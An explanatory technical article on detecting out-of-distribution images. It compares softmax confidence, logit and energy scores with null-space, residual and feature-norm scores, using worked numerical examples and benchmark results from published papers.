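# Feature-norm and residual scores versus softmax confidence for out-of-distribution detection: why they can win and when they lose

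## The task, the basic scores and how they are measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing when a trained classifier receives an input that belongs to none of the categories in its training data. An ordinary image classifier assigns one of its training labels to every input, including these. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that confidently labels a photograph of a crab "clapping", although nothing in its training set had to do with crabs. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) reports a measured case in which a network trained on small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle gave a photograph of a house number one of those ten labels with 99% confidence.

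Rejecting predictions with low confidence would miss both of these pictures. Researchers have therefore looked for warnings in the network's features, the internal description of the image from which it computes its prediction. Scores based on these features sometimes detect out-of-distribution images much better than confidence does, and sometimes worse. Nearly all the evidence about when each does better comes from image classifiers.

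### From image to confidence

Most of a classifier's layers do a single job: they turn the image into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, the feature vector x. A final linear layer then turns x into one raw number per class. These are the logits:

l = Wᵀx + b

W holds one column of weights for each class and b one constant for each class. The logit for a class is the inner product of x with that class's column, plus the constant, so it grows when x is long and points the same way as the column. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities:

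pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

Three simple scores come from the end of this path. In each, a higher value means a more familiar input.

- Softmax confidence, or MSP (maximum softmax probability): maxᵢ pᵢ
- Maximum logit: maxᵢ lᵢ
- Energy score: log Σᵢ exp(lᵢ)

For a three-class network with logits 8, 3 and 1, the confidence is 0.992, the maximum logit is 8 and the energy score is 8.01. Liu and colleagues define energy as the negative of this score and flip the sign for detection. All three scores are post-hoc, meaning an engineer can compute them on a trained network without retraining it and without examples of unfamiliar inputs.

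Softmax confidence is the standard baseline for other scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, where they warned against taking the number at face value. Their handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The baseline still works as long as real digits tend to score higher than the noise.

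That condition gets harder to meet as the number of classes grows, because large datasets contain classes that look alike (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019, *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*). Suppose a network gives a photograph of a small terrier a logit of 12 for each of two near-identical breeds and much lower logits for all other classes. Softmax splits the probability between the two breeds, so confidence drops to one half even though the image is in-distribution. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues argued for skipping the softmax because the maximum logit is still 12.

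*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reported that familiar images tend to have a higher top logit, while unfamiliar ones have flatter logits, with higher scores than usual for the other classes. Flat logits can raise an unfamiliar image's energy score, because the score adds up every class. A thousand logits all equal to 5 give an energy of 11.9, well above that of an image with a single logit of 8 and little else. In the house-number example, energy still separated the images more clearly than softmax confidence did. The house number had an energy score of 7.11 and the familiar picture 11.19, while their softmax confidences were 0.99 and 1.0.

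### Turning a score into a decision

A detector accepts an input as in-distribution (ID), meaning of the kind found in the training data, if the input's score reaches a threshold, and otherwise flags it as out-of-distribution (OOD). Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of ID images pass. FPR95, the false positive rate at that threshold, is the share of OOD images that also pass, so lower is better.

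The other common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ID image scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen OOD image. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90% on the noise images, even though the digit classifier gave them 91% confidence.

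The two measures can disagree, as a small example shows. With 20 ID images and 5 OOD images, there are 100 ID-OOD pairs. The threshold must accept 19 of the 20 ID images, so it is set at the 19th-highest ID score.

Score A ranks four of the five OOD images below all 20 ID images and the fifth above them all. It orders 80 of the 100 ID-OOD pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 80%. The threshold that accepts 19 of the 20 ID images also accepts one OOD image, so its FPR95 is 20%. Score B ranks three OOD images below every ID image and the other two between the 18th- and 19th-highest ID images. It orders 60 + 36 = 96 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 96%, but two OOD images pass its threshold, so its FPR95 is 40%, twice that of A.

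AUROC and FPR95 can disagree about which score is better because AUROC averages over all pairs of ID and OOD images, while FPR95 depends on a single threshold set by the lowest-scoring few percent of ID images. A score can rank most images well and still have a poor FPR95 if a few unusual ID images lower the threshold. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on images of textures and found that replacing softmax confidence with energy improved FPR95 from 59.28% to 52.79% but worsened AUROC from 88.50% to 85.22%. Wang and colleagues found the reverse with BiT, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Averaged over four test sets, energy had a better AUROC than softmax confidence (78.48% against 77.25%) but a worse FPR95 (79.68% against 77.83%).

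The meaning of FPR95 also depends on which images count as positives. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats ID images as positives, which gives the definition above, and the energy and ViM papers do the same. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats OOD images as positives, so its FPR95 is the share of ID images that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. AUROC is the same under both conventions, which is one good reason to prefer it when comparing papers.

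### The images that researchers test on

Nearly all the classifiers are trained on ImageNet-1K or one of the CIFAR datasets. ImageNet-1K, usually called ImageNet, has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, 32 pixels square, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. The difference in scale affects detection considerably. When Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, trained the same kind of network on growing subsets of ImageNet, the FPR95 of softmax confidence rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with all 1,000.

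For ImageNet classifiers, six OOD sets keep coming back:

- iNaturalist: 10,000 photographs from 110 classes of plant that ImageNet lacks, selected by Huang and Li.
- Textures: 5,640 images of surface patterns; some papers drop four patterns that overlap with ImageNet classes.
- OpenImage-O: 17,632 varied photographs that human labellers working for Wang and colleagues judged one by one to be OOD.
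- ImageNet-O: 2,000 images of other classes that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept because a standard network, ResNet-50, labelled them with high confidence. Softmax confidence therefore starts at a disadvantage on them.
- NINCO: 5,879 images in 64 classes, which Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected individually after finding ImageNet objects in many of the older sets.
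- SSB-hard: 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K collection, based on a split that Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, designed to be close in meaning to the ImageNet-1K classes.

Researchers sort out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defined near-OOD images as those that differ from the training data only in what they depict, and far-OOD images as those that also differ plainly in style or source. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD because it contains the same sort of small object pictures, while handwritten digits are far-OOD.

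ImageNet is too varied for the rule to work, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its test sets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them. SSB-hard and NINCO became near-OOD, while iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O became far-OOD. When a paper reports that detectors struggle with near-OOD images on ImageNet, the result therefore follows partly from how the sets were grouped. The grouping is still in use, and *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses the same five sets.

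The benchmark's AUROC figures for the three basic scores, in percent, give a sense of where the baseline stands:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 | 91.10 | 76.46 | 89.57 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |

Skipping the softmax gains more than four points on far-OOD images for ImageNet. Elsewhere it changes almost nothing, and the gaps on CIFAR-10 are about as large as the variation between training runs. These figures are for one network per dataset, trained in a standard way. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 post-hoc scores on 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet with different recipes, and found that the best score depends on the recipe.

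### Principal components and neural collapse

Scores computed from the feature vector need a description of where familiar features usually lie, and principal component analysis provides one. Each training image's feature vector is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and these points vary much more in some directions than in others. The first principal component is the direction in which they vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The components are the eigenvectors of XᵀX, where each row of X is one training feature vector measured from a chosen origin, and each eigenvalue gives the amount of variation along its eigenvector.

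The leading components span the principal subspace. Any new feature vector is the sum of a part inside that subspace and a part perpendicular to it, called the residual. For example, suppose the training features are two-dimensional and all lie on the diagonal, where both entries are equal. The vector (4, 2) splits into (3, 3) along the diagonal and (1, −1) perpendicular to it, so its residual has length √2, about 1.4. The vector (50, 50) is much longer, but its residual is zero because it lies on the diagonal.

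Why should the features of a trained network crowd into a few directions? One answer comes from Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained three families of network on seven datasets, ImageNet and both CIFARs among them, and kept going after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. The features settled into a rigid arrangement, which they named neural collapse. It has four properties:

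1. Within each class, the feature vectors converge on the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as geometry allows.
3. Each class's column of weights in the final layer lines up with that class's mean.
4. The classifier's decision reduces to picking the class with the nearest mean.

With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle and are 120 degrees apart when measured from its centre. With ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees, and with a thousand it is just over 90 degrees.

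Ten class means measured from their common centre add up to zero, so they span only nine dimensions. If collapse were complete, every training image of a CIFAR-10 classifier would land on one of these ten means, and nine principal components would capture all the variation in the training features, even though the feature space has hundreds of dimensions. A feature vector outside this nine-dimensional subspace would clearly differ from the training data.

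Practical networks do not fully reach this state. The four properties describe training images, and *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for which collapse fails on test images. But a detector may not need full collapse. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, Liu and Qin (2023) tracked a ResNet-18 and found that, early in training, the feature vectors of CIFAR-10 images were already closer in direction to the weights of their predicted class than those of house numbers were. By epoch 50, a score combining this alignment with the length of the feature vector reached an AUROC of 94.44% on the house numbers, compared with 91.27% for softmax confidence.

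Training arranges only the features of the training classes this way. The crab belongs to none of them, so its feature vector may be short, point between the clusters, or lie outside the principal subspace, and not all of these differences change the logits.

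## What is lost between the features and the softmax

Computing a softmax confidence reduces a feature vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers to a single number. The final linear layer, the softmax, and keeping only the largest probability each discard information. A network with three features and two classes is small enough to follow through all three steps.

### Feature directions that leave the logits unchanged

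Suppose the class weights are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with no bias terms. A familiar image has the feature vector (4, 1, 1). Its logits are 4 and 1, and softmax gives the first class a probability of e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) = 0.953. Another image, with the feature vector (4, 1, 2), has the same logits because both classes give the third feature a weight of zero. Softmax confidence, maximum logit, energy and any other score computed from the logits alone are therefore the same for both images. If the third feature is always close to 1 in the training data, the second image is unusual, which can be detected from the feature vector but not from the logits.

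The third feature here is the null space of the final layer. In general, the null space contains every direction n for which Wᵀn = 0. Any multiple of n can be added to a feature vector without changing the logits:

Wᵀ(x + λn) + b = Wᵀx + b

Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, used this fact to argue that outlier detection should look at more than the network's output, and based their NuSA score on it. They showed an image before and after adding strong noise drawn from a null space. A person would reject the noisy image as corrupted, but the network's output is the same for both. The better-known adversarial examples are the reverse, since a change too small to notice alters the label.

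The argument applies to any layer with fewer outputs than inputs, including layers well before the last. Two very different images can therefore have the same feature vector, in which case any score computed from the features is the same for both.

### What softmax and its maximum remove

An image with feature vector (10, 7, 1) has logits 10 and 7, and its confidence is again 0.953. Both logits are 6 higher than the first image's, which multiplies both exponentials by e⁶, and this factor cancels when softmax divides by their sum. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it loses their overall level. The maximum logit rises from 4 to 10 and the energy score from 4.05 to 10.05, so these two scores separate the images.

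Liu and colleagues wrote the relation between the three scores as an identity:

log(softmax confidence) = maximum logit − energy score

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for familiar images, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the evidence in each.

The lost level also corresponds to a direction in feature space. In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) looked for a vector p that raises every logit by the same amount, so that Wᵀp = (1, 1, …, 1). In the small example, p is (1, 1, 0), and adding it six times turns (4, 1, 1) into (10, 7, 1). In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they found that p lay almost exactly along the direction, outside the null space, to which the final layer responds most weakly. Their explanation is that moving along p does not change the training loss, so training does not push the weights to respond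 to it. Moving along p therefore changes even the raw logits only slightly.

The last loss comes from keeping one probability out of C. Softmax confidence can be rewritten in terms of the gaps between the largest logit and each of the others:

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap))

Very different sets of gaps can give the same sum. If the terrier photograph from the previous section has logits of 12 for two similar breeds and zero for the other 998 classes, its confidence is about one half. An image with one logit of 6.9 and 999 logits of zero has about the same confidence, though it doesn't strongly resemble any class. The second breed adds about as much to the terrier's sum as the 999 zero logits add to the other image's. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reported that unfamiliar images tend to have flatter logits, but confidence can miss this difference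 because it depends only on the sum.

The maximum logit separates those two images, but it also loses information, because it would stay at 12 if the other 998 logits rose from 0 to 6.

Skipping the softmax improves detection much more in some settings than in others. Hendrycks and colleagues compared confidence with the maximum logit on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, and the maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. In a CIFAR-10 setting, it raised AUROC only from 90.08% to 90.22%. The level of the logits can also make detection worse. On noise images in which every pixel took one of two values at random, their ImageNet network's AUROC fell from 89% with confidence to 79% with the maximum logit.

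Rounding adds a smaller, numerical problem. A detector cannot rank two images by confidence if the computer stores both values as exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens once the top logit leads the others by about 17. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), a paper on finding medical terms in text, lists such ties among the main ways softmax confidence fails, since they can affect both training data and unfamiliar data.

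### When the logits determine the feature vector

The final layer must lose information about the features when the feature dimension N exceeds the number of classes C. The matrix Wᵀ has C rows, so its rank is at most C and its null space has at least N − C dimensions. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the null space has at least 1,048 dimensions, more than half of the feature space.

A network with 768 features and 1,000 classes need not have one. If its weight matrix has the full rank of 768, the logits supply 1,000 equations for 768 unknowns, and anyone who knows the weights can solve for the feature vector exactly:

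x = (Wᵀ)⁺(l − b)

The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which generalises the inverse to matrices that are not square. In such a network the final layer loses no information, so even a score defined on the features could be computed from the logits. Information is lost later, when confidence, maximum logit or energy reduces a thousand logits to one number.

The table applies this count to networks from two papers, *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) and *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024). ViT-B/16 and Swin-B are vision transformers, which process an image as a collection of patches. The others are convolutional networks.

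| Network | Features | Classes | Smallest possible null space |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 1,000 | 1,048 |
| Swin-B | 1,024 | 1,000 | 24 |
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 1,000 | 0 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 100 | 412 |
| WideResNet-40 | 128 | 100 | 28 |
| WideResNet-40 | 128 | 10 | 118 |

A full-rank weight matrix can still make some feature changes hard to detect. With two features and two classes whose weights are (1, 0) and (0, 0.01), there is no null space, but moving the features from (4, 1) to (4, 2) changes the second logit by only 0.01 and the confidence by about 0.0002. Isaac-Medina and colleagues showed that the smallest singular value of the weight matrix measures this weakness. A feature change of length d perpendicular to the null space moves the logits by at least d times that value, and by exactly that much in the worst direction.

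They also tested whether shrinking the null space improved detection. They inserted a linear layer that reduced the number of features before classification, then trained detectors that use the energy score and artificial outliers. For a ResNet-34 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, going from 512 features to 100 lowered the average FPR95 from 39.98% to 35.60%. For a WideResNet-40 trained on CIFAR-10, going from 128 features to 96 lowered it from 33.30% to 29.89%, but going down to 10 raised it to 37.18%. On CIFAR-100, where the original null space may have had only 28 dimensions, cutting the features to 100 left FPR95 about the same, at 73.02% against 72.44%.

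This pattern fits the null-space explanation but is weak evidence for it. The inserted layer is linear, so it and the linear layer after it are equivalent to a single linear layer. In the ResNet-34, at least 412 of the original 512 feature directions still have no effect on the logits, because the inserted layer now discards them. The improvement must come from some change that the smaller layer made to training. Each result also comes from a single random seed.

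### High confidence far from the training data

A network can be confident about an unfamiliar image even when none of these losses is the cause. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up almost any input drives a ReLU network's confidence towards 100%. ReLU, which most convolutional classifiers use between layers, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

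The proof relies on the shape of the function that such a network computes. ReLU networks divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiply an input z by a growing factor α, and it travels outward along a straight line. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and come back, and there are only finitely many regions, so from some point on it stays in one of them. There, the logit for class k is

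α(vₖ · z) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The class with the largest vₖ · z pulls ahead of all the others by an amount that grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns a growing lead into certainty. With two classes, values of 0.5 and 0.4 for vₖ · z, and equal constants, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 100.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same v in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. "Almost every" excludes exact ties for the largest value. The result covers convolutional and residual networks with ReLU, but not vision transformers, whose logits are not piecewise linear. It also does not hold for all classifiers. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training points, assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

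Switching to another logit score does not solve the problem. The maximum logit grows without limit along the same line whenever the winning vₖ · z is positive, and energy grows with it. The feature vector also gets longer, so a score that counts long feature vectors as familiar would accept these inputs too. The residual also grows, unless the features move only within the principal subspace, but a growing residual counts as evidence that the input is unfamiliar.

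Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images, and they tested how much of the effect remains. They searched for the smallest scaling factor that gave random noise images 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. They then forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, and at least 98.7% of them still received more than 95% confidence in every ordinarily trained network.

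Results on ordinary unfamiliar photographs are much less extreme. The CIFAR-10 network in the same study had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test images, 80.0% on house numbers and 76.4% on CIFAR-100. The last two averages are too high for unknown classes, but low enough for an AUROC of about 85% on both sets. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues that confident extrapolation occurs mainly in low-dimensional examples, and reports scores between 75% and 99% for softmax confidence across common image datasets and architectures. According to the summary in *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction*, the larger problem is that unfamiliar inputs produce the same final-layer features as familiar ones. If so, the theorem explains why high confidence is weak evidence that an input is familiar, but accounts for only a small part of the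 errors on standard benchmarks. Overlapping features would limit feature scores as much as confidence.

### Where feature scores should help most

Given this algebra, feature-based scores should have their largest advantage when a network has many more features than classes and the unfamiliar images differ from the training data in ways that have little to do with telling the classes apart. For an ImageNet classifier, the advantage should be larger for a close-up of woven cloth than for an unknown breed of dog, because the new breed differs from the known ones mostly in features that the classifier already uses.

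A serious objection is that an unusual value in the null space may not indicate an unfamiliar image. The final layer ignores the null space because it does not help to separate the classes, but neither do the lighting, the background or the position of the object, and these may vary widely among familiar images. *WeiPer* (2024) reports that projections onto random directions in feature space look much the same for training and unfamiliar images, and suggests that only certain directions carry useful structure. A direction can also vary a great deal among familiar images while mattering little to the classifier. In the ResNet-50, the final layer barely responds to the direction p, yet the principal component of the training features with the greatest variance was also the one most closely aligned with p.

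Zöngür and colleagues ran a comparison that bears on both the prediction and the objection. They split the feature vectors of a ResNet-50 into a part with a strong effect on the logits and a part with little or no effect, which includes the null space. For each test image they measured how closely its features pointed in the same direction as those of the most similar training images, using one part at a time. The score stayed the same and only its input changed. The AUROC figures, in percent, are averages over the near-OOD and far-OOD sets of the OpenOOD benchmark:

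| Input to the score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Part with a strong effect on the logits | 70.18 | 76.34 |
| Whole feature vector | 71.75 | 87.77 |
| Part with little or no effect | 67.51 | 92.74 |
| Softmax confidence, for comparison | 76.02 | 85.23 |

The part that the classifier hardly uses was the best of the three on far-OOD images, which plainly differ from the training data, and the worst on near-OOD images, which resemble it. The exact null space alone gave nearly the same result, 66.43% on near-OOD and 92.20% on far-OOD. Plain softmax confidence beat every version of the feature score on near-OOD images.

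Zöngür and colleagues suggest that training pulls the features of all images, including unfamiliar ones, towards the class directions, while the null space stays much like that of a randomly initialised network. The first claim is plausible, but the second can be only loosely true, because training changes the earlier layers that produce both parts of the feature vector.

The advantage also depends on the network. With MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, the little-used part alone reached an AUROC of 96.42% on textures, compared with 76.49% for softmax confidence. On the plant photographs of iNaturalist, its AUROC was only 70.43%, compared with 85.71% for confidence. This pattern fits the objection if ordinary variation hides the signal except when the unfamiliar images look very different.

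The prediction about dimensions has less support. Wang and colleagues found that ViM, which adds the residual to the logits, gained more on the 2,048-dimensional BiT than on the 768-dimensional ViT, but the ViT had also been pre-trained on a much larger dataset. DeiT is a cleaner test because it is a transformer with 768 features trained on ImageNet alone. On DeiT, the residual by itself had an average AUROC of 84.15%, compared with 79.48% for softmax confidence and 72.80% for energy, even though the network's dimensions do not guarantee a null space. However, the residual had a worse FPR95 than both.

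Yang and colleagues found the same thing with a different residual. They removed only the component of each feature vector along the predicted class's weights, then measured whether the remainder pointed the same way as in training images of that class. This score beat energy by 2.3 points of AUROC on ResNet-50 and by 3.0 points on ViT-B/16, although ResNet-50 has a null space of at least 1,048 dimensions and ViT-B/16 may have none. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with at least 412 null dimensions, it scored 5.0 points below energy. Much of the remainder still affects the logits of the other classes, although Yang and colleagues describe it as what the classifier discards. In a network like ViT-B/16, most or all of the information that gave the feature score its lead may already be in the pattern of the logits, which energy reduces to a single number.

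## The length of the feature vector as a score

The feature-norm score uses the simplest measurement of a feature vector, its length, and treats images with long vectors as familiar and those with short vectors as unfamiliar. It needs no class weights, stored training images or settings, and on some networks it detects unfamiliar images far better than softmax confidence does. On other networks, unfamiliar photographs tend to have longer vectors than familiar ones, so the score ranks them the wrong way round.

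### Why familiar images tend to have longer features

Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, wrote each logit, without its constant, as a product of two lengths and the cosine of an angle:

lᵢ = ‖x‖ ‖wᵢ‖ cos θᵢ

Here wᵢ is the column of weights for class i, and θᵢ is the angle between it and the feature vector x. Doubling the length of x doubles every logit.

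Suppose an image has logits 2, 1 and 0. If the first class is correct, its probability is 0.67 and the cross-entropy loss, which training minimises, is 0.41. Doubling the length of the feature vector gives logits 4, 2 and 0, and the loss falls to 0.14. If the second class is correct, doubling the length raises the loss from 1.41 to 2.14. Training therefore favours long vectors for images the network classifies correctly and shorter ones for hard images. Vaze and colleagues offered this as a reason familiar images have longer vectors.

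However, growth during training cannot fully explain why familiar images have longer feature vectors. In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) trained a network with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Feature vectors got shorter overall during training, but those of familiar images stayed clearly longer than those of unfamiliar images.

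Another explanation, the familiarity hypothesis, is that an unfamiliar image scores low only because it lacks the patterns the network learned to detect, not because the network detects anything new in it. After a ReLU, each entry of the feature vector is zero or positive. Training turns many of the network's units into detectors for patterns that help to tell the training classes apart, such as wheels and windscreens in a classifier of vehicles. A photograph of a crab contains few such patterns, so most detectors output values near zero and the vector is short.

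If this is right, a car half hidden behind a wall should look unfamiliar, because many of its detectors do not activate. A crab sitting on the bonnet of a car should go unnoticed, because the car activates all its usual detectors. An unknown class that shares most of its patterns with a known one should also pass as familiar. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for this last problem, in which classifiers tend to confuse new categories with similar known ones, and with high confidence.

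### The norm as the confidence of a hidden classifier

Park and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, the L1 norm of the feature vector (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) equals the largest logit of a second classifier hidden in the same layer.

To build the hidden classifier, they keep only the signs of the final layer's weights, replacing each positive weight with 1 and every other weight with −1. The hidden logit for class k is the inner product of the feature vector a with the resulting column bₖ:

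hₖ = bₖ · a

The same construction works for earlier layers, with the product of all the later layers' weights in place of the final layer's.

In a small example with four features, two classes have weights (0.9, 0.4, −0.7, 0.2) and (−0.5, 0.3, 0.8, −0.6). Keeping only the signs gives the binary columns (1, 1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, −1). A familiar image with features (3, 2, 0, 1) then has hidden logits of 6 and −2, and its L1 norm is also 6. The norm equals the larger logit because the active units are exactly the ones with positive weights for the first class, so their values add up without any subtraction.

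This match between active units and positive weights is the theorem's main condition. The theorem also requires the binary column of every wrong class to be more than 90 degrees from the feature vector, which makes the wrong hidden logits negative. Park and colleagues argue that training pushes familiar images towards both conditions, because it raises the correct logit and lowers the others. If the match is imperfect, the norm exceeds the hidden logit by a limited amount:

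0 ≤ ‖a‖₁ − hₖ ≤ ‖a‖∞ ‖sign(a) − bₖ‖₁

‖a‖∞ is the largest entry of a. The last factor is twice the number of units whose activity and weight differ in sign, counting a silent unit as −1.

An unfamiliar image with features (4, 0, 4, 1) has hidden logits of 1 and −1 but an L1 norm of 9. The gap of 8 is within the theorem's bound of 16, yet the norm score ranks this image as more familiar than the first one. This happens because the norm adds up all the activations, whether or not they together support any class. Ordinary softmax confidence ranks the two images correctly, at 0.60 for the unfamiliar one and 0.99 for the familiar one.

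The theory is therefore weakest for unfamiliar images, which are the ones the score is meant to detect. Its conditions describe labelled training images, and for an unfamiliar image it guarantees only that the norm is at least as large as the hidden confidence. To conclude that an unfamiliar image has a shorter vector than familiar ones, Park and colleagues also assume that its hidden confidence is lower than that of every familiar image by more than the bound on the difference between its norm and its hidden confidence. If this held for all images, the norm would have an AUROC of 100%.

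In a test of the theory on a network with five hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, the hidden classifiers became more accurate during training, and the gap between norm and hidden confidence shrank. The two are still not interchangeable as scores. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the largest hidden logit had an average AUROC of 94.22%, compared with 92.40% for the L1 norm. This difference would be expected if some unfamiliar images resemble the second example.

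If the norm is a kind of confidence, it should share the faults of confidence. An unfamiliar image that activates the detectors of a known class gets a long feature vector as well as a high logit. Park and colleagues list this overconfidence as a limitation of their approach.

The theorem is also less informative about the L2 norm, which many other researchers use. For d features, the L1 norm lies between the L2 norm and √d times the L2 norm, and √d is about 45 for a ResNet-50. The two norms can therefore rank vectors differently. For example, a vector with 100 entries of 0.5 and zeros elsewhere has an L1 norm of 50 and an L2 norm of 5, while a vector whose only nonzero entry is 10 has an L1 norm and an L2 norm of 10.

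### Training with meaningless labels

The theorem does not depend on what the labels mean. Park and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 images with five different sets of labels, then using the L1 norm to separate these images from unfamiliar ones.

| Labels | Does the norm separate unfamiliar images from training images? | Does this carry over to new familiar images? |
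|---|---|---|
| The ten real classes | Yes | Yes |
| A separate label for each image, with altered copies | Yes | Yes |
| A separate label for each image, without altered copies | Yes | No |
| One of two labels, chosen at random | Yes | No |
| The same label for every image | No | There is nothing to carry over |

Training on random labels was enough to make the training images' feature vectors longer. To fit such labels, a network has to memorise individual pictures, so a long vector shows that a picture was in the training set but does little to identify new pictures of the same kinds of object. The norm must generalise to new pictures to be useful for detection, and it did so only when the images sharing a label were related. It was enough for each label to cover altered copies of a single picture.

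With a single label, the network had no classes to distinguish, and the same units were active for every image. In the other four cases, detection improved as the units became more selective, each active for some training images and inactive for others.

### The negative-aware norm

Silent units add nothing to the L1 norm, so it does not register how many units training has switched off for a familiar image. Park and colleagues therefore proposed the negative-aware norm, or NAN, which divides the L1 norm by the number of active units:

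NAN(a) = ‖a‖₁ / ‖a‖₀

The negative-aware norm is the average value of the active units. An image that activates 40 units at 1.5 and one that activates 120 units at 0.5 both have an L1 norm of 60, but their negative-aware norms are 1.5 and 0.5.

The main ImageNet result comes from a ResNet-50 with contrastive training, which teaches a network to give images of the same class similar feature vectors. This training adds a small network, called a projection head, after the usual features, and Park and colleagues took the norm from the head's hidden layer. They tested the model on iNaturalist, Textures and the scene photographs in SUN and Places. NAN's FPR95 averaged 31.59%, compared with 50.06% for softmax confidence and 39.62% for energy. Its AUROC was 92.32%, but without the division it fell to 57.99%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

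That collapse is specific to the projection head. Park and colleagues repeated the comparison on the ordinary features of networks without a head, with these results in percent:

| Training set | Layer | AUROC, L1 norm | AUROC, NAN | FPR95, L1 norm | FPR95, NAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary features | 93.27 | 93.56 | 40.42 | 38.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Projection head | 92.43 | 94.94 | 43.02 | 30.08 |
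| ImageNet | Ordinary features | 87.09 | 86.33 | 44.67 | 46.56 |
| ImageNet | Projection head | 57.99 | 92.32 | 95.22 | 31.59 |

On the ordinary ImageNet features, the plain L1 norm did slightly better than NAN. It also did better than softmax confidence, for which Yu and colleagues report an AUROC of 81.99% and an FPR95 of 66.95% on the same four test sets with a standard ResNet-50.

Average pooling probably explains much of the difference between the layers. Each ordinary feature of a ResNet-50 is an average over 49 positions in the image, so it is zero only if the unit outputs zero at all 49. The number of active units is therefore less informative about the image than it is in the projection head.

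In the head, nearly all of NAN's performance comes from the number of active units. Park and colleagues also tried a score that only counts active units, ignoring how active they are, and treats fewer as more familiar. Its AUROC on the four test sets averages 91.5%, less than a point below NAN. The FPR95 of 31.59% is therefore mostly evidence that familiar images activate fewer units in this layer, and very little evidence that their vectors are longer. Fewer active units for familiar images is the opposite of what the familiarity hypothesis suggests, unless one counts only the strongly active units.

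Of the four datasets, NAN did worst on Textures, with an AUROC of 88.09%. The best distance-based score reached 96.96%, and the energy score was slightly ahead of NAN at 88.90%. Park and colleagues attribute this to the overconfidence that NAN shares with other confidence scores. On ImageNet-O, which contains images that classifiers mislabel with high confidence, NAN's AUROC was 69.74%.

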